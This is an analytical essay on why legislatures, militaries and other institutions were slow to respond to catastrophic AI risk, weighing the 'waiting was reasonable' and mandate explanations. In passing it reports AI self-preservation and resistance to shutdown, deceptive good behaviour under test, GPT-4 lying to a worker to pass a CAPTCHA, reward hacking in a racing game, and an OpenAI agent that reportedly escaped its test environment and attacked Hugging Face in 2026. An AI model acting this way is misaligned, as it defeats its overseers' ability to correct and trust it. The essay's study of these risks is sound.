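# Why established institutions were slow to take catastrophic AI risk seriously

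## The warnings, the institutions and how to measure a slow response

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes mass death or a lasting collapse of human control, by accident, through deliberate misuse, or through an AI system's own actions. A few mathematicians and computer scientists raised it in the twentieth century, and from about 2000 a small group of writers made it their main subject. Established institutions are those that already held authority when the debate began, including legislatures, militaries, churches, United Nations bodies and academic disciplines. They mostly paid the risk little attention until about 2023, and their responses since then have been uneven.

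These institutions were not obviously slow, though people who worry about AI usually assume they were. A legislature that does not act on a speculative argument for twenty years, then acts when evidence arrives, may have done what it should. Whether "slow" is fair depends on what the argument was, when people made it, what counts as a response, and what one compares it with.

### The core argument

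Writers have put the case in many ways, but most versions come down to five steps:

1. AI may come to exceed human ability in most intellectual work.
2. Its goals may differ from what people want, because nobody knows how to instil the right ones reliably.
3. Whatever its goal, the system will achieve more of it by staying switched on and gathering resources, so it may resist correction.
4. It may behave well while it is weak, so that tests give false comfort.
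5. Once a sufficiently capable system acts against people's wishes, they may have no way to undo the harm.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in nearly all of them. The idea that AGI might lead quickly to superintelligence goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine better than people at every such activity would therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines would design still better ones. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, described two pressures on its speed: each improvement makes AI better at finding the next one, but the easiest improvements come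 first, so returns diminish. They expected a fast explosion, partly because they thought software was scarcer than hardware. By the time somebody wrote the right program, there might be enough hardware to run many copies of it at high speed. The case for concern does not depend on an explosion. AI that gradually surpassed human ability over thirty years would raise the same problem about goals, but with more time to notice and fix mistakes.

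The problem about goals is called alignment. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, define an AI system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Alignment is difficult because people specify goals badly. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) gives a small real example, in which developers rewarded an AI agent for scoring points in a racing game and it learned to circle around collecting points without winning the race. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, imagined a much larger failure, in which people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Neither example involves malice. Bostrom later argued that almost any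 goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, so no one should count on a cleverer machine having wiser goals.

Loss of control is the situation in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. The researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would all seek to preserve themselves, improve themselves, gather resources and keep their goals unchanged. These sub-goals would give them reason to resist correction. An off switch does not obviously solve this. Burden and colleagues describe a result by Nate Soares and others, who asked how much value a system should place on someone pressing the switch. A system that values shutdown too little has reason to prevent it, while one that values it too much has reason to provoke people into pressing the switch. If designers make the system exactly indifferent, it has reason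 to take large gambles and force a shutdown whenever a gamble disappoints.

The possibility that an unsafe AI would behave well under test matters a great deal for institutions, because they normally handle dangerous technology by testing it and learning from accidents. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that such an AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful, since it could never reach its goal if people destroyed it early. Bostrom had already pointed out that humans developed their habits of managing risk by trial and error, on hazards that humanity as a whole survived. He wanted a separate category, existential risks, for those that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's future prospects.

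Some critics question the argument's logic. Much of the early reasoning treats an AI as a maximiser, which picks whatever action scores highest on some fixed measure. Burden and colleagues note that humans do not obviously work this way, and it is unclear whether a superintelligence would. Other critics accept the logic but dispute the urgency. The Brookings commentary treats misalignment as a real problem but recommends spending most time and money on more pressing harms. Such critics usually mean near-term harms, those from AI already in use, such as bias, job loss, surveillance and false information. The commentary relies partly on a July 2025 judgement that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, which progress in 2026 has made out of date. It also relies on money and attention being scarce, which is still true.

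### The warnings, 2000 to 2026

Parts of the argument were in print well before 2000. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge raised the possibility of human extinction in a 1993 essay, which NASA published in a volume of conference proceedings. But a continuous record of warnings starts only around the turn of the century.

- April 2000: the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could end in human extinction, and proposed giving up the most dangerous research.
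- 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first in order to build safe advanced AI and only later to concentrate on its dangers.
- March 2002: Bostrom, then a philosopher at Yale, published his paper on existential risks.
- 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* collected the arguments and drew praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk.
- January 2015: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter in which AI researchers and others called for work on making AI robust and beneficial.
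- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, which put a capable AI system in front of the general public.
- 2023: an open letter in March asked AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments, and in May hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.
- 2026: AI agents caused real security incidents, among them a July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which the evaluation group METR investigated.

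Joy had co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee, and his argument reached people close to the US government within months. Karin (2000), who directed a US supercomputing partnership, reported in July that the essay was "getting a lot of buzz". Joy was less happy with the response. Colleagues who knew the dangers told him that this was nothing new, that experts had already written about it, and that universities were full of bioethicists who studied such things.

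The early warnings also presented AI as one risk among several. In one paper, Bostrom ranked the ways intelligent life might come to a sudden end, roughly by probability, though he said he meant the order mainly as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, then nuclear war, then the shutdown of a computer simulation that humanity might be living in. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth. An official who read the paper in 2002 and followed its ranking would have worked on nanotechnology, and something similar happened in Washington.

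### Four levels of response

Responses to a warning differ in how much effort they require from an institution. The lowest level is a mention, when someone with authority names the risk in a hearing, a speech or a statute. A formal assessment takes more effort because the institution has to assign people to study the risk and report back, as a panel of AI researchers did in 2009. The next level is a commitment of money or staff, followed by a binding rule that others must obey. Institutions need not go through these levels in order, and a binding rule ranks high even if it does little good.

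The US Congress reached the lowest level of response early, more than ten years before *Superintelligence* came out. On 9 April 2003 a House committee held a hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, asked the witnesses how long it would be until artificial intelligence surpassed human intelligence. According to the House Science Committee's *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), their answers ranged from 25 to 45 years, and the political scientist Langdon Winner hoped it would never happen. Sherman then proposed an amendment, which SpaceNews described as adding the possible development of "non-human intelligence" to the research on societal and ethical concerns. The act became law that December, and its text, in the United States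 Code's *Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2018), includes "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" among the concerns that the federal programme must consider.

Congress also asked the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US government, to assess whether the responsible development of nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines. The council's *Statement of Task* repeats the six topics that Congress wanted covered, the last of which was the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. That topic had mostly disappeared by the time of the council's report, *A Matter of Size* (2006). The report's summary does not mention AI, and in it the committee explained that its analysis of responsible development had focused on environmental, health and safety research. The committee wrote in the relevant chapter that ethical and social concerns "were not a central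 issue for its deliberations".

The federal nanotechnology programme, which spent about $1.1 billion in 2005, set a target of spending 4 percent of its 2006 budget on research into ethical, legal and social implications. Congress had put AI under that heading, but the projects that the committee described concerned public dialogue, education and the social effects of nanotechnology. In the autumn of 2026, members of Congress were still introducing bills to place binding restrictions on superintelligence.

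So the same legislature named the risk before almost anyone else but has been well behind others in regulating it. The importance of the mention is easy to overstate, because one member got it into the law as one item on a list of worries about a different technology. Congress did not thereby declare that such AI would be dangerous. Sherman himself went further. In *Engineered Intelligence*, Sherman (2007) called intelligence beyond the human level a more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons. He remembered the 2003 witnesses as agreeing on roughly 25 years, which was the bottom of their range, and he feared that society would ignore the problem until it arrived.

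### Three yardsticks for "slow"

One way to judge how slowly an institution responded is to count the years since somebody first made the argument. Counting to 2023, that gives 58 years from Good's paper, 30 from Vinge's essay and 23 from Joy's, so nearly every institution was slow by this measure. But the measure penalises institutions for ignoring arguments that later looked good, without crediting them for the arguments they were right to ignore. Joy, for example, thought a breakthrough to molecular assemblers, tiny machines that could build almost anything and might copy themselves out of control, was quite likely within twenty years, but it did not happen. The astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote his own book about the dangers of the century, put Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe". Burden and colleagues, who take AI risk seriously, call that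 scepticism perfectly reasonable, because the ideas then had neither a formal framework nor observations to support them.

Institutions look much faster if their response is timed from when strong evidence appeared. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety. That attention did not last everywhere, and by the Paris summit of February 2025 policymakers had moved away from existential risk, according to the Brookings commentary. This measure also depends on what one accepts as evidence. ChatGPT showed that AI had become capable, not that it was dangerous. Someone who wants evidence of danger might start from tests in which models deceived people. In one, GPT-4 pretended to have a vision impairment so that a hired worker would get it past a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep machines out. Someone else might start only from the incidents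 of 2026, which are too recent for almost any institution to be called slow.

The people who gave the warnings reject this measure. They argue that if a system can hide its aims and the harm is permanent, strong evidence may come too late to use. Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded in 2010 that nobody could have much confidence in human-level AI arriving within a few decades, but they still wanted safety plans to allow for it because the stakes were so high.

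The last measure is comparison with other hazards, and the result depends on which hazard is chosen. The response to AI looks fast next to the response to climate change. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how carbon dioxide would warm the planet. President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers raised the matter in 1965, and in 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would bring about three degrees Celsius of warming. Governments set up a standing scientific assessment in 1988 and agreed on a framework treaty in 1992. Industrial countries did not accept binding limits on emissions until the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which took effect in 2005.

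The response to AI looks slow compared with the response to recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 other scientists objected to the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg's plan to put genes from a tumour virus into bacteria, and he postponed the experiment. Berg's group published the first joined DNA in 1972. In 1974 he and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, and at the Asilomar conference in California the next year biologists drew up voluntary safety guidelines. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules that its grant holders had to follow, although nobody had been harmed.

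| Hazard | Argument | Evidence | Early binding rule | Years from argument | Years from evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1896, Arrhenius | 1979, academy panel | 1997, Kyoto Protocol | 101 | 18 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1971, objections to Berg | 1972, first joined DNA | 1976, US grant rules | 5 | 4 |
| AI | 2000, Joy | 2022, ChatGPT | 2024, EU AI Act | 24 | 2 |

Most of these dates could be set differently. Starting the AI row with Good, for example, would change 24 years to 59. The evidence column also mixes two kinds of evidence. The climate panel estimated the size of an effect, while joined DNA and ChatGPT only showed that a technology worked. Neither climate nor biology is quite a fair comparison for AI's institutions. Limiting emissions meant changing how whole economies ran, which is a good excuse for delay. Restraint was unusually easy for the biologists because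 the people asking for it were the ones doing the experiments, there were few laboratories, one public funder could enforce the rules, and there was hardly any industry to object. Joy saw in 2000 that robotics would lack those conditions because competing companies were developing it for profit.

### Six explanations

The people who gave the first warnings soon began explaining why so few others had joined them. Joy thought there was "no profit in publicizing the dangers". Bostrom suggested that the technologies were too new, that the subject was speculative and fell between disciplines, and that people dislike thinking about depressing things. Later debate has produced six main explanations.

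The most charitable explanation is that waiting was reasonable, because the evidence was weak and institutions had better-established dangers to deal with. Another is that the risk fell outside every institution's mandate, meaning the matters it has the authority, money and duty to handle. A third is that people who spoke up could expect to lose out in hiring, promotion, funding or votes. Some blame the low standing of the people giving the warnings, since outsiders who cannot check an argument rely on credentials and other signals of credibility. Others hold that public bodies no longer needed to do the work because private philanthropy had taken it over. And some think that governments and armed forces understood the warning well enough but were more afraid of falling behind a rival.

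Several of these explanations could be true together, but they predict different patterns of response. If institutions were waiting for evidence, most should have acted at about the same time, soon after 2022. If mandates were the obstacle, the institutions whose duties already came closest to the problem should have acted first, whatever the state of the evidence. If rivalry was the reason, some armed forces should have taken the danger seriously early and built the systems anyway.

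## The view that waiting was reasonable

Most explanations of a slow response look for a fault in the institution. On this view there was no fault to find, because legislatures, armed forces and academic disciplines gave catastrophic AI risk roughly the attention that the evidence justified at the time. The case has five premises:

1. Before about 2022, no AI system showed the abilities that people feared.
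2. Earlier forecasts about AI had mostly failed.
3. Nobody had an agreed method for putting a probability on the danger.
4. The evidence for near-term harms was much better.
5. Acting on a false alarm has costs.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), is the fullest recent statement of the outlook behind these premises. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. Researchers may invent an AI method quickly, but companies then have to build products from it, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners got little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until they redesigned their factories around production lines. If AI spreads in the same way, institutions will have time to deal with problems as they appear. Narayanan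 and Kapoor were advising governments in 2025, but their argument applies more easily to 2005 because AI could do much less then.

The argument from slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* applies to job losses but does not fully cover catastrophe. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without waiting for workplaces to reorganise. For that risk, they rely on society's defences instead. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

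### The evidence before 2022

The first premise is mostly true. Until 2022 the case for loss of control rested on thought experiments and on small failures such as the agent in the racing game. Misuse is a partial exception. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers got an AI system for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of them possibly deadlier than any known. The system produced only a list of molecules, and making a weapon would take much more, but it showed one of the feared abilities before ChatGPT was released.

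Institutions had good reason not to regulate dangerous AI systems in 2010, since none existed, but that was a much weaker reason not to study whether they were coming. In the institutions' defence, the experts who did look at the question, including the 2009 panel of AI researchers and the staff behind a 2016 White House report, saw little cause for urgency.

Failed forecasts gave officials another reason for doubt. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, hoped that ten men could make significant progress in two months. But sceptics have a poor record too. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for many decades. And some early forecasts have not failed yet. The dates that witnesses gave Congress in 2003, for instance, fall between 2028 and 2048. An official who knew this history had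 reason to distrust anyone's dates, including those of people who said there was plenty of time.

### Probabilities without a method

Advocates of action often quote a probability of extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that such numbers have no sound basis. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact without having seen one, because physics lets them extrapolate from thousands of small impacts. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond, so forecasters have only their own judgement to rely on.

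Estimates of the risk differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

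Narayanan and Kapoor show why a good forecasting record is not enough reason to trust someone's estimates of rare events. Two forecasters might both know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. For an event with a true chance of one in a million, that forecaster's estimate is too high by a factor of 10,000. But such events make up a small part of anyone's record, and each error barely affects the score. Under the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts, the two forecasters' average scores differ by about the square of the 1 percent floor, or one in 10,000. The number of forecasts needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so it would take about a hundred million to tell them apart. Under the Brier score, which grades by squared error, it would take about a trillion.

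This is a strong argument against writing laws around a particular number, but it does not show that the number is small. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal notes that counting deaths caused by AI so far would probably produce a very low estimate, but only for today's technology, not the technology people worry about. In a reply titled *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman (2024), an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends stated probabilities because they let others check later who was right. Uncertainty also counts against confident predictions on the other side. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but no record of past cases supports that forecast either.

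Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, since the true risk may be zero and research could help to show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The comparison is awkward for anyone who merely waited, because the astronomers resolved the question by taking further measurements. The equivalent for AI would have been public money for research into the danger, well before 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to fund research on risks and to treat gathering evidence as a goal in itself.

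### Present harms and the charge of distraction

Near-term harms leave records that regulators can use. One American company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Nobody can produce a comparable figure for superintelligence. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023), an essay by four AI researchers in the magazine Noema, argues that governments and academics should therefore start with surveillance, biased decisions and manipulation, where the harm is documented, because governments can pass only so many laws a year and academics can study only so many problems.

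In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp make a related case on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated systems. They say they take long-term risks seriously but reject multiplying a small chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live, because the result outweighs any concern about people alive now, including their basic rights. They also describe a slower route to disaster, in which rights violations weaken democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against grave threats. By their account, holding companies responsible for present systems is also a way to prevent catastrophe.

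So the fourth premise is true, but it supports neglecting catastrophic risk only if work on that risk competes with work on present harms. Many critics say it does, because talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found little support for this argument. Critics say that such talk fuels investment, but ChatGPT is a better explanation for the investment. Critics also say that it draws politicians' attention to imaginary future systems, yet in September 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check these examples.

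*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, tested the charge in three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. The headlines about catastrophic risk raised their concern about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms.

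That is good evidence that worrying about one danger does not make people worry less about another. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a parliamentary committee has limited time to divide between the two. The two camps also want some incompatible policies, and more attention would not remove that conflict. Richards and colleagues point out that limits on releasing AI models openly might help to prevent an uncontrollable AI, but could make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies.

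In September 2026, after the experiments, *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) still described the apocalyptic talk of AI company chiefs as misdirection. Yet Barrett also describes a meeting with a member of Congress in New Jersey where neighbours asked about both resource-hungry data centres and self-improving machines taking over the world, and apparently neither subject displaced the other.

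### The cost of a false alarm

Kapoor and Narayanan cite the US government's attempt to restrict encryption as a warning against trying to keep advanced AI in few hands. The government feared that criminals would use encryption to hide their messages, so it restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it should always have a way to read private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption became the foundation of online banking and commerce. Kapoor and Narayanan expect restricting AI to go worse. They think rivals would catch up within months, so the state would need ever more control over what people could publish and build. A society that relied on keeping AI scarce would also be very vulnerable when somebody leaked a model or found a cheaper way to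 train one.

These drawbacks apply to heavy restrictions. Governments can also hire technical experts, protect whistleblowers, require companies to report incidents or strengthen the defences of hospitals and power grids, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend all of this however AI develops. In May 2026 they called the US government's record on such preparation "underwhelming", and they could point to no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support. So the leading advocates of treating AI as normal think governments were right to hold back on drastic measures but have been too slow to take these milder steps.

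### Will there be time to act later?

Waiting is also reasonable only if people will still be able to act once the danger is clear, an assumption the five premises leave out. Richards and colleagues argue that they will, because a hostile superintelligence would need people to supply electricity, chips and data centres until the whole economy ran automatically. Each step towards such an economy, or towards giving AI control of weapons, would be a checkpoint at which people could stop. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that commercial use provides another checkpoint. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important.

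Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those before superintelligence exists and those after. They dismiss the later ones because a superintelligence could persuade people, break into computers and copy itself. That reply assumes the kind of power that Narayanan and Kapoor deny AI will have. Swoboda and colleagues' doubts about the earlier checkpoints are harder to answer, because they concern people. Somebody has to recognise that a system is about to become dangerous, but new abilities often surprise its developers. Competing companies then have to stop, but no AI laboratory joined the pause that the March 2023 open letter called for.

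In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, dismissed the danger by asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of misuse. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a small test of his 2016 argument. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, OpenAI's agent got out of its testing environment between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI reportedly did not notice until Hugging Face described the attack publicly on 16 July. The agent was also still being tested, whereas *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that the risks will come mainly from deployment.

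But Hugging Face did notice the attack, and had contained it before OpenAI knew about it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face had to defend itself with Chinese models because the Trump administration had made OpenAI and Anthropic limit what their models could do in cybersecurity. Two months earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan had warned that restrictions could have this sort of side effect.

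### A low bar for large dangers

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks that people who demand strong evidence have misunderstood safety. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) states the rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. For example, emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one is much worse. Price was answering a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. He argued that its editors could not possibly have had the expertise to be so sure.

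Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's managers put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude standard for AI. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in ten million per flight, and in Price's view a danger to the whole species should be no greater.

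The comparison with Challenger gives too much credit to the people warning about AI, as Price partly concedes. The Challenger engineers had designed the part that failed and had data on it. The aviation figure is based on millions of flights, and AI has no comparable record. If the probability needed to justify concern is set low enough, every imaginable disaster qualifies. Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty for unbelief is supposed to make belief in God rational, however unlikely it is that God exists.

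Price also differs from Narayanan and Kapoor on who bears the burden of proof. He places it on those who want to set the danger aside, while they place it on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. Both views could be right, because it takes much more evidence to justify a ban than an inquiry.

### What waiting is worth

A simple calculation shows how far the disagreement depends on timing. A precaution pays when

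probability of catastrophe × loss × share of the loss averted > cost of the precaution.

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 units, and a precaution costing 40 units would avert a quarter of that loss. These numbers are invented, but they show how the decision depends on the probability of catastrophe. The precaution is worth buying if that probability is above 1.6 percent. It is therefore worth buying at the median AI expert's estimate of 3 percent in the forecasting tournament, but not at the median superforecaster's 0.38 percent.

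Now suppose the 3 percent chance of catastrophe reflects uncertainty about what kind of technology AI is, and that the government can find out by waiting. There is a 10 percent chance that AI is a dangerous kind, in which case the probability of catastrophe is 30 percent, and a 90 percent chance that it poses no such danger. Acting now costs 40 and averts an expected loss of 75, for a net gain of 35. If the government waits until it knows which kind AI is, it acts only in the dangerous case, where it gains 750 minus 40, or 710. Because that case has a 10 percent chance, the expected gain from waiting is 71. This is about twice the gain from acting now, because there is a 90 percent chance that waiting saves the government from spending 40 on a danger that doesn't exist.

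But the information may come too late to use. If the chance of that is above about 51 percent, acting now is better than waiting. This threshold falls as the loss grows. With a loss of 100,000 instead of 10,000, a 5 percent chance of learning too late is enough to make acting now better.

| Choice (loss of 10,000) | Chance that evidence comes too late | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | does not matter | 35 |
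| Wait | 0% | 71 |
| Wait | 60% | 28 |
| Spend 5 on monitoring, then wait | 30% | 45 |

The last row assumes that monitoring halves the chance of learning too late. Under that assumption, waiting while monitoring does better than either acting immediately or waiting without monitoring, roughly as the asteroid example suggests.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for policy because nobody knows the probabilities. Their better objection, which Price's rule does not address, concerns the share of the loss that restricting AI would avert. They believe restrictions would make catastrophe more likely. If they are right, that share is negative, and no probability or size of loss can justify the restriction.

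### What the view predicts

If institutions were waiting for evidence, their responses should follow what AI systems do, whoever reports it. That means little action before ChatGPT and a further rise after the incidents of 2026. Institutions with similar duties should also have reached similar positions. (The prediction is weakest for armed forces, because *AI as Normal Technology* explicitly leaves out military AI.)

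The broad timing fits this view, apart from exceptions such as the 2003 hearing. After the July attack, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share security tools. Platformer regards the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort, though also as a sign of how widely the attack had roused the industry. But timing alone cannot settle much. ChatGPT gave officials new evidence and also made voters and journalists care about AI, so politicians would have acted in the same year whether they were following the evidence or the news.

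Advocates of this view should also respond to evidence, and to some extent they have. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor described unreliability as a major barrier to useful AI agents. By May 2026 they and three colleagues saw "mounting evidence" that agents could work alone for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks without getting stuck. The two had already explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that institutions would have to react nimbly to effects that nobody could foresee. In the May 2026 essay on government intervention, they wrote that they did not expect the transition to be smooth by default.

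Their conclusion has not changed. In a July conference lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will study the prospects of such self-improvement, among other things. They now call for "dramatic institutional change", but still expect human organisations to set the pace and still treat alignment as one defence among many.

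*AI as Normal Technology* names a discontinuity as the condition for changing its view, while most participants in this debate have named no condition at all. But this one may be too narrow. The paper also predicted that AI would take over AI research gradually, with no single moment of breakthrough. If that happens gradually but over three years instead of thirty, there may never be a discontinuity, and institutions waiting for one would have little time left.

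## The view that the risk fell outside every mandate

Watching a possible danger while waiting for evidence only works if the watching is somebody's job. On this view it was nobody's. Officials could ignore the argument about AI without thinking it weak, because it always looked like somebody else's business. The process has four steps:

1. A new issue arrives, and the institution sorts it into a category it already has.
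2. The institution passes the issue to the unit that owns the category.
3. That unit deals with the part it recognises, using the methods and money it already has.
4. No other unit has a reason to pick up the rest.

In the American nanotechnology act of 2003, for example, Congress treated superhuman AI as one of the ethical concerns about nanotechnology, and the question went to a National Research Council committee of nanotechnology reviewers. The committee concentrated on environmental, health and safety research and mostly left AI out, though apparently no one argued that the danger was unreal.

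Catastrophic AI risk fits this process badly. The risk is global, so no national body can treat it as its own. It is also unprecedented, so no unit has handled anything similar. Governments tend to create a responsible body after a disaster, so a risk without a past case has none. The United States, for example, created its Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 2001.

### Why governments neglect rare disasters

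The American judge Richard Posner set out a general theory of why governments neglect catastrophic risks in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He gave a short version in Project Syndicate's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, a year after the Indian Ocean tsunami. A once-in-a-century disaster is as likely next year as in any other year, but the chance that it happens during a politician's four-year term is only about 4 percent. A politician who pays for precautions therefore bears a definite cost to avoid a small chance of blame. Officials also have so much to deal with that they ignore any risk below some threshold. If the risk is global, small countries wait for large ones to pay, and large ones are reluctant to do so because it would reward the small ones for waiting.

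Posner did not think that AI was being neglected. In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) notes that Posner quickly set aside superintelligent machines because they would need decades of scientific advance. He concentrated on asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. Parson agreed that all four deserved more attention, but found Posner's general method thin and unevenly applied, with each conclusion resting on arguments specific to that risk.

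Two of those risks show that an institution can take responsibility for a danger without a past case. Some people feared that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might start a chain reaction that would crush the Earth into a ball about 100 metres across. Brookhaven and the European laboratory CERN both assessed the risk, though nobody had ever seen such a reaction. The collider had a known operator and start date, whereas in 2004 nobody was about to switch on a superintelligence. NASA was given responsibility for asteroids, and by 2006 astronomers had catalogued 159 of an estimated 200 to 250 large ones that pass dangerously close. But this responsibility did not bring much funding. Posner complained that NASA was spending only $4 million a year on the mapping, out of more than $10 billion.

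In *Predictable Surprises* (2004), Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins were more interested in how organisations fail. Bazerman's *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* defines such a surprise as an event that catches an organisation or nation off guard even though it had the information to anticipate it, and gives cognitive, organisational and political reasons why this happens. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014), he asked about people who brush off bad news: "did I not notice or did I notice and not act?" He thought the answer was often somewhere in between, which describes Congress in 2003 fairly well. The concept is harder to apply to a catastrophe that has not happened, because it is much easier to tell after the event which information mattered.

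The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) looked at hazards such as asbestos, which a British factory inspector reported as harmful in 1898 and Britain did not ban until 1999. Its account of BSE, or mad cow disease, is closest to the mandate view. British vets identified BSE in late 1986. Because it was a cattle disease, it fell to the agriculture ministry, which also looked after farmers' interests. The ministry did not consult the health department about the danger to people until 1988.

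The agency chose cases in which the warnings had proved right, which makes ignoring warnings look worse than it is. A second volume in 2013 partly addressed this by examining 88 supposed false alarms, and found that only four were really false. But most of the hazards the agency studied had left victims or damage that scientists could examine, and the early warnings about AI had no such evidence behind them.

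### How a risk register scores a danger

Many governments keep a list of the worst things that could happen to the country. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) describes how Britain compiled its list, the National Security Risk Assessment, which covered about 130 risks in 2019. Each department looked for dangers in its own policy area and wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each one. Officials scored each scenario from one to five for impact and for likelihood over the next two years, with each extra point meaning a tenfold increase. The impact score was an average across matters such as human welfare, economic damage and disruption to essential services. For each risk, one department then led the planning.

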